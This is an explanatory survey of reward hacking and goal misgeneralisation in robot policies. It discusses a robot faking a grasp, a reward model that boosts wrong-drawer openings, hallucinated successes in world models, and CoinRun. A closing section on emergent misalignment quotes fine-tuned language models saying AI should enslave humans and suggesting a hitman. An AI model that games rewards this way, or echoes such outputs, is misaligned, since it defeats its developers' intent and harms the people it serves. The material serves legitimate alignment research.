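Reward hacking is a case of specification gaming, in which a policy satisfies the letter of an objective but defeats its purpose. (In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the reward can be correct and the policy still learns to pursue something else.)

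In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp an object, with a reward based on people's comparisons of short video clips of its attempts. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers then added lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 cases in which AI systems found solutions that surprised their developers. They argue that the same optimisation produces both exploits and useful discoveries. They also describe a hypothetical household robot that is supposed to put everything where it belongs but is rewarded for reducing visible clutter. It could score well by hiding things in the wrong cabinets.

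Replacing the human judges with a general-purpose vision-language model doesn't solve the problem. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm on a nut-assembly task and used such a model to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The model often counted attempts as successful too early, for instance when the arm had only picked the object up.

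Their remedy leaves the judge unchanged and rewrites its instruction. A second vision-language model proposes new wordings, and the method keeps the one that best separates finished from unfinished moments in a few demonstrations. It scores each wording $p$ by

$$O(p) = \mathrm{TNR}(p) + 0.01\,\mathrm{TPR}(p)$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished moments that the judge correctly rejects and TPR is the share of finished ones that it correctly accepts. The small weight on TPR makes false successes far more costly than missed ones. It also creates a trap. A wording that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, while one that accepts 95% of the finished moments and wrongly accepts 1% of the unfinished ones scores only 0.9995. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovers once it reaches an always-reject wording, so they run it several times and keep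 the best result.

### When a new solution is unwanted

Unplanned solutions aren't always exploits. In one of SimpleVLA-RL's simulated tasks, the robot has to move a can next to a pot. In the demonstrations it grasps the can, carries it over and puts it down, but after reinforcement learning it pushes the can into place. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut" and present it as a discovery.

The researchers had encouraged such discoveries by making the policy's choice of actions more random during practice and letting training raise the probability of rare actions faster. They also discarded groups of attempts that had all succeeded or all failed, since these give the policy nothing to compare. The changes raised success rates by 10 to 15%, but they don't favour good new strategies over loopholes, because both earn the same reward.

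Whether pushing the can is unwanted depends on the situation. If the can is sealed and the table is clear, pushing may even be better, since the robot can't drop it. If the can is open and full, or a glass stands in the way, the person would probably object. The reward is 1 in all these cases, provided the can ends up in the right place. It seems reasonable to call a new solution unwanted if the person who gave the instruction would object to it for reasons the reward doesn't measure. Designers can add constraints to cover some of those reasons, as in SafeVLA's safety-constrained training, but only the ones they think of.

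The simulator's check can't confuse the can with another object, because the program stores each object's identity. A reward model has to identify the can from the images.

### Reward models that score videos

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained two models that score a whole attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). Robot datasets contain mostly successes, so the researchers had to create failures by changing a video's instruction or cutting the video off before the robot had finished. In reinforcement learning on a real robot, scores from the larger model, RoboReward-8B, produced better policies than scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but human scores produced better policies than either.

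They also asked whether a more accurate reward model leads to a better policy. On three simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts correlated strongly with the success of the policies trained with it ($r = 0.83$). They concluded that testing a reward model on recorded attempts is a good way to predict how well it will work in training.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built a model of the same name on a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and trained it on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. The model estimates how far the task has progressed after each frame and whether it is complete. In an expert demonstration, the target for progress rises evenly, so it is 0.5 halfway through. Failed attempts have no such obvious target, so the model also learns to pick the better of two recordings, which lets it use failures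 that nobody has scored.

Liang and colleagues tie the reward to the instruction by pairing recordings of two different tasks, choosing one of the two instructions, and setting the progress target for the other recording to zero. Doing the wrong task well should then earn nothing. But two tasks from such a varied collection probably differ in much more than the object the instruction names. Given the instruction "open the middle drawer", the reward model can reject a recording of somebody wiping a table because it shows no drawer being opened, without learning which of several drawers the instruction means. This resembles the scene shortcut in LIBERO-Object, except that here the reward model would be the one to learn it.

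### The wrong drawer

Developers usually trust a reward model if it scores successful attempts above failed ones and the robot's success rate rises when they train on it. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model can pass both tests while the robot increasingly acts on the wrong object.

In the main experiment, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. If the arm pulls it more than 20 mm further and fails at the requested task, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure. Before reinforcement learning, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

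The researchers trained copies of this policy on different rewards, with 5,040 practice attempts per training run. They measured the results from the drawers' positions in the simulator, and the reward models never receive those positions. As a control, they trained some copies on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
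|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes rose in all five Robometer runs. The margins of error are 3 to 5 points, so the control's 1.6-point rise is consistent with no change. Only the reward differed, so the reward must have caused the additional wrong-object failures.

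Robometer's published recipe rewards progress at every step and ends an attempt once the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of the failures involving the wrong object passed this success test, but only 73% of the real successes did.

A second starting policy, already partly trained on learned rewards, showed a smaller effect in the same direction. Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting state before and after training. Across five runs, 302 attempts that had failed in some other way became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Few attempts moved directly between success and the wrong drawer (45 one way and 50 the other). Training had mostly made the robot better at opening drawers and had done little to improve its choice of drawer.

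The researchers then ran the policies on a real arm in front of a matching cabinet, with no further training and 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% before reinforcement learning to 24.2% after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measure. The wrong-object failure rates after training on the two rewards differ by 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

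These policies are diffusion policies, each trained for a single task, rather than VLA models. Luo and colleagues chose them because they could repeat every training run. The result is still relevant to VLA models, because developers train them with the same reward models and the explanation depends on how the reward scores the policy's attempts, not on the policy's architecture. VLA models also reach for wrong objects often enough that training could amplify the behaviour. The size of the effect in VLA models is unknown. A VLA model receives the instruction, which might make it easier for the model to learn to tell the right object from the wrong one, but only if the reward favours the right one.

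### How training multiplies mistakes

Reinforcement learning often balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the initial policy produces the rollout $\tau$, $\pi(\tau)$ the same for the new policy, and $r(\tau)$ the reward. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

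The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. A large $\beta$ keeps the new policy close to the old one, and a small $\beta$ lets it chase the reward. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_\tau \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(\tau) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

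$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its best value, zero, when $\pi = \pi_\beta$. So the optimal policy is the initial policy with every rollout's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to add up to 1.

For simplicity, we can assume that the initial drawer policy's successes and wrong-object failures all score 0.6, its other failures all score 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.4.

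| Outcome | Before (%) | Score | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Before × $e^{r/\beta}$ | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2 | 0.6 | 4.48 | 77.1 | 30 |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1 | 0.6 | 4.48 | 63.2 | 25 |
| Other failure | 68.7 | 0.2 | 1.65 | 113.3 | 45 |

Successes and wrong-object failures both nearly double, while fumbled attempts become less common. The ratio of successes to wrong-object failures stays the same. When $\beta$ is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts, which is about 0.33 here. The scores in the table are illustrative but close to the real ones. Robometer gave the initial policy's successes an average of 0.64, its wrong-object failures 0.61, and all its attempts together 0.32.

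Training can therefore make the robot open the wrong drawer more often even if the reward model doesn't score that above opening the right one. If the model does score it higher, even slightly, strong optimisation eventually lowers the success rate too. If wrong-object failures scored 0.65 instead of 0.6, for example, the success rate would still rise with $\beta = 0.1$, to 41%. With $\beta = 0.02$ it would fall to 9%, and nearly all the other attempts would open the wrong drawer.

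Luo and colleagues saw this happen in a more restricted experiment, where the policy stayed fixed and training only chose among 24 sets of starting noise for it. In one run with Robometer as the reward, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A run with the simulator's measure as the reward reached 54 successes. When training can change the whole policy, the formula is only an approximation, because the policy can also learn new behaviour.

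### A good average that hides a bad comparison

Robometer separated successes from failures fairly well overall on the initial policy's attempts, but it barely separated successes from wrong-object failures. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 for a perfect reward model and 0.5 for one that guesses. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 across all failures, but only 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

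The overall figure is a weighted average of the AUROCs for the two kinds of failure:

$$A = \lambda A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. Of the 512 attempts, 424 failed, and 72 of those failures involved the wrong object, so $\lambda$ is about 0.17. The AUROC was .539 against wrong-object failures and .914 against the others, so the AUROC against all failures is 0.17 × .539 + 0.83 × .914 = .850. Most failures are attempts that barely move anything. These are easy to recognise, and they account for most of the average.

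The overall AUROC can be high even when the comparison that matters, between successes and wrong-object failures, is worse than chance. Across 20,992 attempts by policies descended from the second starting policy, the AUROC was .813 overall but only .372 for that comparison. In 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest, the robot had opened the wrong drawer.

Robometer appears to detect that a drawer is opening but not whether it is the drawer named in the instruction. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

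None of this contradicts the correlation that Lee and colleagues found, because they measured how often the policy succeeded, and success also rose in the drawer experiment. Accuracy on recorded attempts may predict how much success improves but not how the remaining failures change.

### Checking a reward before training

The formula uses only the initial policy's attempts and their scores, so developers can apply it before training. Luo and colleagues run the initial policy once, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score it with the reward model. If the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. This takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Without a simulator, a person can label the attempts from video.

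The difficult part is deciding which attempts a wrong-object failure could replace. In the drawer task, it could replace any attempt. In a second task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a decoy cube next to it. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so every decoy it stacked took the place of a target. The right comparison is therefore between stacks of the decoy and stacks of the target.

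Robometer happened to score stacks from one of the two positions higher, whichever cube stood there. The researchers therefore predicted that training would favour a near-red decoy in that position, and wrong-object stacks did rise, from 20% to 69%. They predicted the opposite for two other arrangements, and in both, training reduced wrong-object stacks from 18% to zero.

The check gave the right answer in all nine studies that used it, and seven of those predictions were made before training. That is a good record, but it covers only two tasks and a few rewards. On the real arm, Robometer gave the initial policy's wrong-object failures an average score of .59, compared with .10 across all of that policy's attempts, so the check would have flagged the reward there too.

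A high AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures does not replace the check. In the restricted drawer experiments, this AUROC hardly correlated with how much wrong-object failures grew (.10). The gap between those failures' average score and the overall average correlated with that growth at .80.

### Removing credit for the wrong object

Training for a shorter time doesn't solve the problem, because wrong-object failures increase from the start of training. Neither does subtracting the score an attempt gets when the instruction names the other drawer, because Robometer doesn't reliably tell the drawers apart.

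To fix this, Luo and colleagues propose removing the credit an attempt earns by moving something the instruction doesn't name. After each simulated attempt, they copy the simulator's state, put all unnamed objects back where they started, render the images again and give the new images to Robometer. If the arm has opened only the upper drawer, these images show that nothing in the cabinet has moved.

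The average score for wrong-object failures fell from .61 to .19, below the new overall average of .27, while successes still scored .61. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's measure. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on ordinary Robometer scores. Both sets of policies succeeded about equally often.

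Re-rendering the images without putting anything back made no difference, which confirms that the reset was responsible. A simpler rule, giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moves, also failed because successful attempts often nudge the other drawers and so lost their reward too.

The method works without human labels but requires a simulator that can move objects back. It would also need adjusting for tasks where the robot must move something the instruction doesn't mention, such as a cabinet door in front of the requested bowl. Where labels are available, a classifier trained on them may be enough. With the second starting policy, using such a classifier as the only reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures, and combining it with Robometer didn't help further.

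### Success that happens only in a world model

Practising on a real robot is slow, and somebody has to reset the scene after every attempt. Conventional simulators avoid this but are hard to match to a particular room. A world model is a simulator learned from recordings of the robot. The policy outputs an action chunk, the world model generates the next few camera images, and the policy uses those images to produce its next chunk. A reward model then estimates from the generated images whether the attempt succeeded.

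The world model builds each new piece of video on its own earlier images, so a small early error can grow. Suppose each piece has a 2% chance of containing a serious error. After 64 pieces, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.98^{64}$, or about 73%. For example, the gripper may close just beside a banana, but the video may show the banana rising with it. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, call such mismatches between imagined and real outcomes hallucinations.

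Training reinforces these false successes. Many methods, including DeepThinkVLA's, score each attempt relative to the others in its group. If one imagined attempt in a group of eight appears to succeed and the other seven fail, the apparent success scores 2.65 and the failures score −0.38 each. If that success is a hallucination, training pushes the policy most strongly toward the attempt the world model got wrong. As the policy changes, it also produces movements that are not in the world model's training data, which makes further errors more likely.

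The reward model may be working correctly, because the images do show a robot holding a banana. Only a test outside the world model would reveal the mistake.

### Limiting what the policy learns from hallucinations

WoVR tries to reduce hallucinations in three ways:

- The world model always receives the first image of the episode along with the most recent ones, which keeps the scene from drifting. During its training, the researchers add a little noise to the recent images so that it learns to cope with its own imperfect output.
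- Some imagined attempts start from a recorded moment shortly before the robot usually fails, so the world model has less to imagine before the decisive contact. With the 2% error rate above, five pieces of video would contain a serious error only about 10% of the time.
- Partway through training, the researchers run the improved policy outside the world model and use the new recordings to update the model.

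Jiang and colleagues tested this on LIBERO with OpenVLA-OFT, starting from one demonstration per task. Each method could use 2,500 attempts per suite in the actual benchmark. WMPO, an earlier method, also trains the policy inside a world model but lacks these safeguards. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Training | Average of four suites | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5 | 13.8 |
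| Reinforcement learning in the benchmark itself | 44.6 | 14.6 |
| WMPO | 50.9 | 13.8 |
| WoVR | 69.5 | 35.8 |

Reinforcement learning in the benchmark itself did poorly because 2,500 attempts are too few for it, whereas a world model can generate as many imagined attempts as computing power allows. WMPO did not improve on the long tasks, as one would expect if errors accumulate.

Removing either safeguard lowered the average on two of the suites. The full method averaged 82.5%, compared with 79.7% without the late starting points and 77.5% when all 2,500 recordings came from the initial policy. Most of the improvement over the 50.0% from imitation remained in both cases, so the more stable world model probably accounts for much of it.

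In the training curves from before the update, the policy's success rate inside the world model could keep rising while its success rate in the benchmark lagged behind. The gap narrowed after the update. A developer who looked only at the success rate inside the world model would have overestimated the policy.

WoVR also raised average success on one real arm from 51.1% to 80.0% over three tasks, and on a less precise arm from 15.5% to 28.9%. These figures count only completed tasks, so wrong-object failures may have risen along with success, as they did in the drawer experiment.

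A follow-up, *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), divides long tasks into stages. Imagined attempts start at the beginning of a stage and earn a reward for completing it. The method also smooths the policy's random variations, because jerky movements make the world model hallucinate more. On a real robot, the success rate for packaging a phone, a four-stage task, rose from 30% to 75%.

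A different approach is to accept that some imagined attempts will be wrong and give them less weight. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a detector that gives each eight-image piece of video a hallucination score $H$ between 0 and 1. It learned from generated videos that the researchers had compared with real footage of the same actions. The reward $R$ then becomes

$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

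where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the discount. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $H = 0.5$, an apparent success earns 0.85 instead of 1.

In a test on 50 video clips labelled by people, the detector reached an AUROC of .94. Image quality alone scored .31, worse than guessing, so a sharp picture doesn't indicate that the world model is right.

Starting from one demonstration per task, HaWMPO raised average success on three LIBERO suites from 48.7% to 63.7%. WMPO reached 56.8%, and WoVR reached 60.9% in a version without the later update to the world model. HaWMPO's detector added 8.0 points on LIBERO-Spatial but lowered success on LIBERO-Goal from 64.0% to 61.6%. A stronger discount, $\alpha = 1$, raised success on LIBERO-Goal to 66.2%, so the right strength depends on the tasks. Chen and colleagues found it by trying several values on the same suites.

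The formula also works poorly when successes are rare. If only one attempt in a group appears to succeed, discounting its reward from 1 to 0.7 changes nothing, because the method then divides by the standard deviation, which has shrunk by the same factor. Training therefore reinforces a false success as strongly as it would without the discount. The discount matters only when the group contains other apparent successes that the detector rates as more reliable, or when it reduces the reward to zero.

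On a real humanoid robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for imitation alone. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

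## Does a misbehaving robot have a wrong goal?

Training on Robometer made a robot open the wrong drawer more often because the training rewarded that mistake. The robots that delivered the usual groceries instead of the requested ones had never been rewarded for doing so. Alignment researchers have different names for these two cases, and some of the names attribute a goal to the model. Whether a robot has a goal affects what to expect from it in a new situation. If something blocks its first approach, a robot pursuing a goal should find another, while a robot repeating a habit should fail.

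### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms *base objective* and *outer alignment problem*. The base objective is the measure, such as a loss or a reward, that training uses to select a network. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers want. Robometer left such a gap when it scored the wrong drawer almost as high as the right one.

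The *inner alignment problem* arises only if the trained network is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the network. That inner objective can differ from the base objective, which is the one used to train the network. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red might go to other red objects in a maze where the doors are blue.

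Behaviour alone can't show that a network is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without searching for a way to do it, because its designer already found one. Hubinger and colleagues call whatever a system appears to optimise its *behavioural objective*. By this definition, they note, even a bottle cap arguably has an objective, which is to behave as a bottle cap does.

Many researchers use "inner misalignment" more loosely, for any mismatch between what a model learned and what its training measured. Applying the term in its strict sense would require evidence that a VLA model searches internally, and the probing, patching and masking experiments didn't test for that. SEAL does search among proposed movements, but it does so outside the VLA model, using a criterion that SEAL's designers chose.

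### The CoinRun experiment

Goal misgeneralisation is a more practical concept because it applies whether or not the system runs an internal search. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the tests, the researchers put it in a random place that the player could reach. The agent still skilfully reached the right-hand end but generally ignored the coin.

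The reward was correct, but getting the coin and going right earned the same reward in every training level. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. Xing and colleagues got a similar result on a real robot arm when they added a third object to the demonstrations.

As in LIBERO, the success rate hides the problem. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent running right often hit the coin by accident. When it missed, it could end up jumping against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it.

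The agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to go right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

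### Wrong deliveries as goal misgeneralisation

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the concept beyond reinforcement learning. They consider a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well. The model doesn't need to represent the goal internally or "desire" to pursue it. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task but behaves consistently with a different goal.

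In one example, researchers gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about arithmetic with two unknown quantities. In each dialogue, the computer asked for the missing values before answering. When they then asked Gopher for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" Gopher could do the sum, but its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question first.

A robot that skilfully delivers the wrong groceries clearly behaves consistently with another goal, but it is less clear whether it is capable of the intended task. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable if a little tuning would make it do the task well. Jiang and colleagues' models had learned to pick up every requested object in some other scene, but may only have learned to reach for the place where it stood in that scene.

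π0.5 has the best claim to the capability, because blocking its direct pathway made it succeed with moved objects far more often, without any training. OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA may be unable to find the requested object at all. Their wrong deliveries would then be failures of capability, although an onlooker would see the same thing.

Langosco and colleagues also distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a faulty reward by how the policy scores on the measure it was trained on. The score is low if the policy has misgeneralised and high if it is exploiting a faulty reward. The wrong drawer scored well on Robometer, so that failure lies in the reward. If someone recorded a person fetching the requested milk from one of LIBERO's scenes, the behaviour-cloning loss would penalise a policy that reached for the ketchup. The loss is correct here, but training never applied it to such a case. One could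 still blame the objective, because developers choose the demonstrations as well as the loss formula.

A robot that starts work without an instruction fits neither category well. The usual demonstrations don't define what a robot should do when it has no instruction, so there is no correct objective for it to have misgeneralised.

### A goal or a habit?

Langosco and colleagues made the difference between a goal and a memorised movement precise by comparing two explanations of a path $\tau$. In one, an agent pursues some reward $R$. In the other, a "device" follows some fixed rule $d$:

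$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each reward or rule is before anyone sees the path. If the policy earns little reward but the agent explanation fits its paths better on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation.

A test of this used a small grid world where the start and the goal had been fixed in training. One policy went to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, and the agent explanation made its path about 8 million times more probable than the device explanation did. The device explanation was about 14 times more probable for another policy, which had memorised the route and moved randomly when it started somewhere else.

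The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for a robot arm researchers would have to disturb it and watch. Suppose someone asks for the milk and the arm heads for the ketchup, the usual object in that scene. Three explanations lead to different predictions:

| Disturbance | Its goal is the ketchup | Its goal is the ketchup's usual place | It repeats a memorised movement |
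|---|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the ketchup | Follows the ketchup | Closes at the old place | Closes at the old place |
| Someone pushes the arm aside | Returns to the ketchup | Returns to the place | Carries on from there and misses |
| A box blocks the usual route | Goes around the box | Goes around the box | Hits the box |

Most of the available evidence concerns the first row. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, most models went to where an object had been before it was moved. This is evidence against the object being the goal, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations. The replays in π0.5 look like pure habit, but Grant and colleagues forced them, so they aren't evidence of how the model behaves without intervention.

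The other two rows require a test of recovery, and such tests are rare. *CARE* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this purpose and points out that most robot benchmarks start from predefined states and offer little support for testing recovery from failures partway through a task.

*What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, an engineering student's account of training a VLA model for a household robotics challenge, contains some informal evidence. After a failed grasp, the robot backed up, turned and tried again, and after hitting a door frame it changed its angle of approach. According to the student, no demonstration contained these retries. But the robot also carried a box to the garage and left without putting it down. Earlier in the project, the policy had learned to continue whatever movement the joints were already making, so it couldn't start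 one.

Retrying after a failed grasp is weaker evidence of a goal than it seems. If a policy has no memory, its input after the failure is much like its input before the first attempt, so the same learned response produces another attempt. A detour that appeared in no demonstration would be stronger evidence, especially if it led to something nobody had asked for.

### Is the word "goal" useful here?

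People can say that a robot has a goal without claiming that its network contains anything like a wish. Shah and colleagues draw on the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. For example, the hypothesis that the CoinRun agent's goal was to go right correctly predicted that it would pass through the wall.

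The word also marks a difference in risk. In another of their examples, a simulated agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that chose the wrong order, the agent followed it competently and incurred repeated penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did little harm. Similarly, a skilful robot with the wrong goal will deliver the wrong medicine, which a clumsy robot may never manage to do.

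The main objection is that talk of goals can attribute a preference to a network that has only failed to distinguish two things. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) examined CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help. The results suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, the agent didn't value the right-hand end of the level more than the coin, because it never distinguished levels with a coin from levels without one. As a result, methods that used the internal state to decide when to ask for help triggered requests only after the agent had already made a mistake.

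For VLA models, "scene shortcut" and "instruction shortcut" currently describe the evidence better than "wrong goal". A robot with the goal of fetching the ketchup would follow it across the table, but most of the tested models go to its old place instead. Their behaviour also isn't very stable. Without an instruction, the GR00T checkpoints often acted differently when only the random noise changed. Saying that a robot has a wrong goal would be justified if it kept finding new ways to reach an outcome nobody had requested, but there seems to be no controlled demonstration of this in a VLA model so far.

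### Emergent misalignment in language models

Goal misgeneralisation concerns one specific wrong behaviour, but narrow training can also make a language model misbehave in many ways at once. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this *emergent misalignment*. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked it selected questions unrelated to programming. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested hiring a hitman to deal with an unwanted husband. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

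Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters as well as their content. They describe the resulting behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", so it isn't evidence of a wrong goal in the CoinRun sense.

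In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (February 2026), Gulati and Raval found the effect in Gemma3-4B, a small vision-language model of the general kind that VLA models build on. They fine-tuned it on photographs of faces paired with racist answers to questions about the people shown, then tested it on 250 general questions about images and 150 text-only questions. Another AI model scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 100. The average was 70.7 with images and 41.2 with text alone. Before fine-tuning, the average on the image questions was 1.4.

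Gulati and Raval conclude that text-only tests may greatly underestimate the problem. But the text-only and image tests used different questions, and the image questions were closer in form to the training data, so the images may not explain the whole difference. The scores are also high partly because the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question.

### How far the effect spreads

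The form of the training data strongly affects emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful advice as code and insecure code as advice while keeping the content the same. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. They also found that the further a test question lay from the training data in the original model's activations, the less harmful the answer tended to be after training (average rank correlation −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset). In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training and test questions in more similar directions when those activations overlapped more.

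Rao, Gong and colleagues (July 2026) showed in *An Emergent Mirage* how easily surface features can mislead researchers. They trained a language model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to undo the misalignment, and the model then resisted further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were of similar length, most of this apparent recovery disappeared and the model became misaligned again. They still reproduced emergent misalignment, but concluded that earlier demonstrations may overstate how robust it is.

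The rival explanations for these results lead to different predictions about robot movement. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to features inside the model that correspond to a misaligned character. If such a character influenced everything the model did, it might influence movements too. Li and colleagues reject this account, partly because prompting a model to play an evil character doesn't produce the same decline with distance. If they are right, training on harmful text should affect joint movements relatively little, because these movements have little in common with written advice.

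*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also gives some reason to expect a weak effect. It found that misalignment spread more evenly to new subjects than to new tasks. A model trained to tutor badly in one subject tutored badly in others, but a model trained on harmful critiques was much less prone to bad tutoring. Switching to controlling a robot arm is a much bigger change than switching from critique to tutoring.

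### From text to movement

There appears to be no published test of emergent misalignment in robot actions. Gulati and Raval leave robots to future work. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compares eight kinds of written misbehaviour across eight models and 13 training datasets. In the nearest robot experiment, Chen and colleagues trained π0 only on safe tasks, and it then carried out harmful instructions. That isn't emergent misalignment, because the training was harmless and π0 was doing what it was told.

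The effect would matter in a VLA model only if it persisted through robot training. In Gemma3-4B, training on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated domain lowered the score from 70.7 to 40.8. VLA training uses far more data, but nobody knows whether recorded movements would lower the score as harmless text did.

Whatever survived would then have to change the robot's movements. In π0, altered activations in the vision-language model could reach the action expert, but nothing in the demonstrations links a harmful tone to a harmful movement. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) notes that nobody explicitly designed the action representations in existing VLA models to match the distinctions language makes. A model like RT-2, which uses the same network to produce text and movement tokens, might be more likely to move differently as a result.

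A model that behaves well in one kind of output doesn't reliably behave well in another. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmful requests in two forms, asking for either a written answer or a point or box on an image, which a robot could act on. The models refused requests for a point or box less often than requests for a written answer, by 31 to 59 percentage points depending on the subject. A model could therefore start behaving badly in text without its movements getting worse, or keep behaving well in text and still move harmfully.

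Harmful training could also affect the robot more directly. *RoboAlign* (2026), which trains a vision-language model on robot movements before turning it into a VLA model, acknowledges that unsafe movements in that data could bias the robot towards unsafe actions, but doesn't test this. If a separate planner gives the instructions, the robot could cause harm even if misalignment doesn't carry over to movement, because a misaligned planner could write a harmful instruction that an unaffected VLA model might carry out.

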